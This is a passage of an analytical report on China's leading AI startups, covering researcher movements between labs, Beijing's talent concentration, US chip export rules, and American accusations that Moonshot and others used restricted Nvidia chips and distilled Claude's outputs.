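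Nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' engineering vacancies were for campus recruits. Government policy encourages this because officials want universities to place students in jobs before they graduate. Hiring new graduates also suits a lab that can't match a large firm's pay, as long as it has enough experienced people to train them.

### Moves between labs

The largest known transfer of staff from a tiger took place around the end of 2024, when employees moved from 01.AI to Alibaba. StepFun lost part of its video team in June 2025. Guo Yichen, who runs the AI startup CapGo, told Bloomberg that some founders of the same generation had given up and joined large firms, which offered steady pay and plenty of computing power. Researchers at small labs might well leave for the same reasons.

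DeepSeek has lost important people too. Former staff now lead work on ByteDance's and Xiaomi's models, according to Tech Buzz China. DeepSeek puts an asterisk beside authors who have left. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has asterisks beside at least five people who had none in December 2025: Daya Guo, Bingxuan Wang, Haoran Wei, Haowei Zhang and Kezhao Huang. Guo was one of 18 core contributors to R1 and had worked on all of the first five papers.

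Guo's departure also shows how author lists can make a team look more stable than it is. DeepSeek still credits people after they leave, so the 31 people credited on every DeepSeek paper, a group the Hoover update reports had "held steady in size", may include some who have left.

Large firms lose people as well. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, stepped down in March 2026, according to several news reports. Moonshot has hired researchers from Huawei's AI research lab, including Liang Chen, who works on models that handle both text and images. Flood Sung, another former Huawei researcher, worked on reinforcement learning at Moonshot and now also lists a robotics company, XVI Robotics, on his public profile. All four of Moonshot's founders were still at Moonshot in September 2025.

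American companies recruit from the same pool. By Tech Buzz China's count, seven of the first 11 hires Meta publicly named for its superintelligence lab were of Chinese origin. The hires came largely from OpenAI, Apple, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI founders and researchers not to travel to the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If such limits are common, they could help Chinese labs keep their staff, but they could also discourage researchers abroad from returning to China.

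### Beijing and Shanghai

Wu and colleagues found that 63% of the Chinese labs' vacancies with a stated location listed Beijing, and 93% listed Beijing, Shanghai or Hangzhou (where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters). American labs are more concentrated, with about 85% of their vacancies in San Francisco. Wu and colleagues think competition between Chinese provinces, which subsidise local companies, may be one reason for the difference.

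Within Beijing, the centre is Haidian, the north-western district that contains Tsinghua and Peking University. Moonshot started with fewer than 30 people in Haidian's Zhongguancun technology area, a few kilometres from Tsinghua. Researchers can change employers without moving house, and a professor such as Tang can work at both a university and a company. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) also cites capital and official support as reasons for the city's rise. Yizhuang, a development zone in the city's south-east, offers returning founders housing, offices and investment.

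MiniMax and StepFun are based in Shanghai, but a company there can't easily ignore Beijing's researchers. MiniMax set up a research subsidiary in Shanghai on 3 November 2021 and another in Beijing 15 days later, according to its listing document. It also recruits abroad and had 16 vacancies in San Francisco in June 2026.

### Does home-trained talent explain the labs' success?

Zegart and Johnston regard DeepSeek as evidence that China can now produce leading AI researchers without help from American universities. Their figures support this, despite errors in the OpenAlex data, and the Carnegie study shows that the supply of such researchers extends far beyond one company. Without that supply, half a dozen startups could hardly have built research teams while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were also hiring.

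A Tsinghua network or a team from one employer doesn't explain why some of the tigers did better than others, because the companies that dropped out had similar advantages. Baichuan and 01.AI recruited in the same city as Zhipu and Moonshot. Baichuan's founders had worked together before, like those of MiniMax and StepFun, and 01.AI's Lee had been at Microsoft, like StepFun's Jiang. Anyone who looked only at the successful labs could overstate the importance of these backgrounds.

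Foreign experience also mattered more than the headcounts suggest. The 80 DeepSeek authors with American affiliations were the most cited group in the Hoover update, with an average of 4,108 citations, though name errors may inflate this figure. Yang received much of his research training at Carnegie Mellon. Training at Microsoft Research Asia is hard to classify as foreign or domestic, because students there learned from an American company without leaving Beijing.

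Author lists don't show how much each person contributed. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* paper credits 199 authors, but the list doesn't show whose solution to the training problem made the model possible. DeepSeek's R1 paper is more helpful because it separates 18 core contributors from the other 176. If other labs did the same, researchers could check whether the people who did the central work had different backgrounds from the rest. They could also compare the backgrounds of the teams at Baichuan and 01.AI with those at labs that kept developing frontier models.

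## What official statements and accusations show: chips and training on American models' outputs

American export rules have made it harder for Chinese startups to buy or rent the best AI chips. In November 2026, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal because of these rules. American officials also accuse Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips, and accuse several Chinese labs of training their models on the outputs of American ones. Officials have not published the government information behind the chip accusation. Anthropic has given figures to support the accusation about training, but no one can tell from them how much of the Chinese models' ability came from American models.

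### How the American chip rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips suppliers may export to China. It introduced broad limits in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the rules, and DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on one of these, the H800. Jin and colleagues note that the government later began to require licences even for the H20, another chip made for China, and that this cost Nvidia several billion dollars in unsold stock.

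| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| January 2025 | BIS puts Zhipu on its Entity List |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy Nvidia's H200 if the government gets 25% of the revenue |
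| January 2026 | BIS starts to judge H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips in other countries and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

The January 2026 rule gave the startups a narrow legal way to buy a strong chip, the H200. Each shipment had to come directly from the United States after independent testing there, and BIS expected to refuse applications to send H200s to China from anywhere else, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the government collects its share through a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States. China may not have wanted the chips. On the day BIS announced the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased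 by the US* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

The startups could also rent chips abroad. A lab in Beijing can send its training program to a data centre in Malaysia and download the finished weights, so no chip enters China. A rule has limited this since 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from using computers in third countries to get round the controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

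*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the rule's threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these would need about four months for the 3.0 × 10^24 calculations estimated for Kimi K2's pre-training, and just over a year for the 9.7 × 10^24 estimated for K3's. A Chinese lab can therefore still rent enough computing abroad for experiments and smaller models, but hardly enough for a new flagship. Splitting the work between several sites may not help, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

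The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Moonshot reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. On 23 November BIS also blacklisted a Singapore company, Megaspeed, and six other entities in Southeast Asia because of a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had previously denied wrongdoing.

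### Zhipu on the Entity List

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added ten Zhipu entities to its blacklist, the Entity List, saying that they were helping to modernise China's military through advanced AI research (*Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security*, 2025). A supplier needs a licence to send American goods or technology to a listed company, and BIS generally refuses to grant one, according to Malay Mail (2025).

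The committee in charge of the list can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

Zhipu said that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Its sales have not suffered. The list restricts Zhipu's purchases but not its sales, and developers around the world use its models.

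The effect of the January 2025 listing on Zhipu's research is harder to judge. In 2025 the firm switched from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service, which a company that can't import chips might well do. Its founder, Tang Jie, has also given limited computing power as a reason for not building a bigger model. But MiniMax was not listed, and its M3 had fewer parameters than Zhipu's GLM-5, so the listing can't be the only reason models stayed small. The listing may matter more now, because Zhipu is unlikely to benefit from the easier H200 rule while BIS generally refuses licences for companies on the list.

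### What MiniMax and Zhipu say about their computing power

At an event in Shanghai in December 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model a score of 50 out of 100. Chi and Xu report that he said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. He described M4's sparse attention and its use of solid-state drives as responses to the shortage, and promised a stronger version soon.

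Yan had something to gain from this modesty, since a low score for M4 raises hopes for its successor and a chip shortage makes MiniMax's efficiency look more impressive. He is still probably right about the shortage, but American rules may not be the only cause. Serving customers takes up chips that could train models, and MiniMax's debts to suppliers nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, so money may also have been tight.

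Zhipu sounds more confident. It told Yicai (第一财经) that it was running its models cheaply on Chinese chips at the scale of 100,000 cards (circuit boards that carry AI chips). Its board secretary, Xiao Lei, said on the August results call that the question was no longer whether Chinese chips could do the work but whether they made economic sense.

The number of cards is a poor measure of computing power, because a slow card counts as much as a fast one. Xiao made a similar point on the call, saying that Zhipu cared about "effective" computing, meaning chips that it had installed, could run reliably for long periods and used to produce tokens. The claim also covers only inference. Xiao said that Zhipu used its own clusters, rented ones and purchased services for training and inference, but he did not say which it used for each.

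### Training and inference on Chinese chips

A new kind of chip is easier to use for inference than for pre-training. In inference, one copy of a model may run on a few dozen chips or fewer, and if it fails, the other copies keep running. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all of them. The software also has to calculate how to change every parameter, which inference doesn't require.

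DeepSeek has published the most detailed recent figures for inference. On 1 December 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Chi and Xu, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The model typically began to answer after 277 milliseconds, probably because the servers had already saved most of the text from earlier requests, and then produced 138 tokens a second. At off-peak prices, each card brought in about 118 yuan an hour.

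That figure allows a rough check of Zhipu's claim. If 100,000 cards each earned 118 yuan an hour around the clock, they would bring in about 8.8 billion yuan a month. Zhipu's platform earned about a tenth of that in August, or 12 yuan per card per hour. Zhipu's cards may be slower than DeepSeek's, or many may be idle or serving free users. DeepSeek's figures may also come from an unusually busy system. The comparison doesn't disprove Zhipu's claim, but it suggests that the 100,000 cards do much less paid work than DeepSeek's figure would imply.

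The state telecoms company China Telecom reportedly trained Xing4.1-Preview entirely on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, using Huawei's MindSpore software. The model has 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. Ascend chips are strong at the large multiplications that make up most of a model's work but weaker at some other operations, so engineers from the two companies adapted the model's design to the chips. Together with changes to the training system, this raised training speed by 15% to 30%. In late November China Telecom streamed live data from more than 8,000 of the chips for three days. This is better evidence than a press release that the cluster was running, but it doesn't show how good the model was.

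Meituan's larger model used a cluster of 50,000 Chinese cards, and ByteDance's research division says it pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. All these examples come from large firms, and from a state newspaper that wants to show China catching up. They make it likely that a tiger could train a large model without Nvidia, but they don't show that it could do so as quickly or cheaply. Moonshot's interest in the Indonesian data centre suggests the company still preferred Nvidia's chips.

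### The accusation about servers in Thailand

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips. These belong to the Blackwell generation, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. He said Moonshot had used the servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

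Some later reports made the accusation sound more definite. A week afterwards, *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), a Bloomberg report (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars), said that a White House official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted chips. In the remarks Reuters quoted, Kratsios had said only that such training was likely and had not tied the chips to a particular model.

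Moonshot had not responded to requests for comment by 29 July. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Nvidia said it operated on the basis that no such loophole existed, according to Sun Media's *白宮指控月之暗面竊取美AI模型* (2026). BIS told The Information that it was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. An administration official described talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List as preliminary, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*.

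The Indonesian deal makes the accusation more plausible, because it shows that Moonshot wanted Blackwell chips and was willing to use them in Southeast Asia. But Moonshot gave up the deal when the new rule came out, so it may have believed that renting chips abroad was legal until then. The November rule states that some earlier arrangements of this kind were already illegal, a claim Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". If Moonshot bought the servers in Thailand, as Kratsios's word "acquired" suggests, it would have a weaker defence than if it rented time on someone else's. A contract or shipping record could show whether it bought or rented.

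American officials had already made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. In February 2026 a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, and that the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of this, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official wouldn't say how the government got this information. If DeepSeek was likely to remove the signs, an outsider who found none would learn very little, so only the government's own evidence could settle the matter.

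### Accusations of distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs often do it with their own models, as Zhipu did for GLM-4.5. The dispute is about labs that collect large numbers of answers from a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. It said the three had used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot made more than 3.4 million of these through hundreds of accounts, and was trying to acquire Claude's abilities in areas such as reasoning, programming and using software tools, according to the German broadcaster DW.

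In April a White House memo accused China of distilling AI models on an industrial scale, an accusation that seemed to rest on American companies' suspicions (Reuters, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). In July Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026).

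China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Its translators point out that the ministry rejected the accusation while arguing that distillation was common in both countries. In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026).

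### Did it happen?

Anthropic's February accusation is the most credible, because Anthropic can see which accounts used Claude and what they asked. Outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to particular labs, and Anthropic competes with all three. But it gave specific numbers for named companies, and Moonshot would not have needed fake accounts just to try Claude on a few tasks. On this evidence, the labs probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale. Account records don't show whether the labs trained on those answers, though training is the most obvious reason to collect so many.

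Other signs are weaker. Users noticed in January 2026 that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. But a model could learn this from the many conversations with Claude posted online. Bessent said the authorities had found American models' watermarks in many Chinese models. A watermark can be a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which another model may learn when it is trained on that model's text. Most of the Chinese models' weights are public, so independent researchers could check this claim if the government published its test.

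The claim about Fable 5 and K3 is harder to assess. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had time to use them (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic had suspended access to Fable in mid-June because of American export controls (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). Access returned on 1 July, 15 days before K3's launch, but Moonshot could also have collected outputs before the suspension.

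Either way, Moonshot must have done most of K3's pre-training before it could use Fable. But a few weeks of access could still have helped with post-training, the last stage. Zhipu turned GLM-5.2 into the much stronger GLM-5.3 with only a month of post-training.

*Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, responds that Moonshot has published K3's design, including its new attention methods. The published design is good evidence that Moonshot did original research, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a lab can train a model of its own design on another model's outputs. Evidence about the training data would be more relevant, but Moonshot disclosed none at launch.

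### Is it unlawful?

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters noted in November, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Anthropic also says the three labs broke its limits on where people may use Claude. If its account is accurate, they breached its terms. Using fake accounts might also be illegal, depending on the facts and on which country's courts heard the case.

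American officials speak of stolen intellectual property, which is harder to establish. American copyright law generally doesn't protect text written without a human author, so Anthropic may not own the copyright in Claude's answers. It could argue that the labs took trade secrets, but a court would have to decide whether the answers Claude gives to millions of people reveal any.

The government can punish Moonshot without winning such a case, because a committee can vote to add a company to the Entity List on the grounds that its activities threaten national security. American businesses disagree about whether it should. Anthropic and other large developers want tighter limits on Chinese labs, while startups including Hugging Face argue that a ban would mostly hurt American companies. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse a hacking attack when the leading American models refused to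 help, according to Sun Media.

The Commerce Ministry's charge of a double standard has some support, since an American lab has used a similar technique with a Chinese model. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic sells access to Claude on condition that customers don't train competing models on it.

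### How much of the models' quality does it explain?

An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several in the same month, also speaking to Reuters.

If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pre-trained K2. Claude's answers could therefore have provided only a tiny part of K2's general knowledge. But in post-training, a few million good examples can make a big difference.

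Independent research suggests that the benefit of training on another model's outputs depends on what the examples cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters were impressed at first, because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. More specific tests showed little improvement on tasks that were rare in the training examples. The researchers concluded that the best way to improve open models was to build better base models.

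DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) found a much larger benefit for reasoning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on about 800,000 examples, most of them showing R1 working through a problem. The model then scored 72.6% on a school mathematics competition. A base model of the same size, trained with reinforcement learning but no teacher, scored 47.0%. DeepSeek is one of the companies accused of distilling Claude, but the teacher in this experiment was DeepSeek's own model, so the result has no obvious bearing on the company's defence.

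The two results are compatible, because worked examples can teach a capable base model to use what it already knows but can't supply all the knowledge and skill it lacks. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges were more than four times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, so they could have been enough to matter. Each exchange may have been less useful than one of DeepSeek's examples, because American companies often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, while R1 shows all of it.

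The State Department has been more cautious than some American officials. In an April cable quoted by Reuters, it said that models built through unauthorised distillation seem to perform comparably "on select benchmarks" but don't match the full performance of the original. K3 partly fits this description, since it ranked near the top when people compared answers but did much worse at building cyberattacks. But a lab with too few chips to do as much reinforcement learning on difficult tasks might well produce the same pattern without any distillation.

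Distillation can't explain everything the Chinese labs have done. Moonshot could not have learned from Claude's answers how to keep a trillion-parameter model stable during training, or how to reduce the computation that attention requires. Coding models also learn a great deal through reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, which requires no teacher model. The effects of distillation and reinforcement learning are hard to separate afterwards, because a model that starts with good examples solves more of the practice tasks and so learns more from them.

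The most direct way to measure what the American model's answers contributed would be to train the same base model twice, once with the answers and once without, and compare the results, keeping everything else the same. Moonshot could do this with K3, but it would be expensive and the company has little reason to publish the result. Independent researchers could run a smaller version on an older open model, but the benefit there might be larger or smaller than in K3.

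Moonshot's records would also help by showing how many of K3's training examples came from other companies' models and at what stage it used them. Anthropic has records of Claude's answers to the suspect accounts. Because K3's weights are public, Anthropic could test whether K3 assigns those answers a higher probability than similar answers Claude gave to other customers. A clear difference would be strong evidence that Moonshot trained on the suspect accounts' answers, but it wouldn't show how much they improved K3.

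If distillation was the main reason Chinese labs were catching up, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen if American labs manage to block most of it. But the November chip rule may also slow Chinese labs over the same period, and it would be hard to tell the two effects apart.
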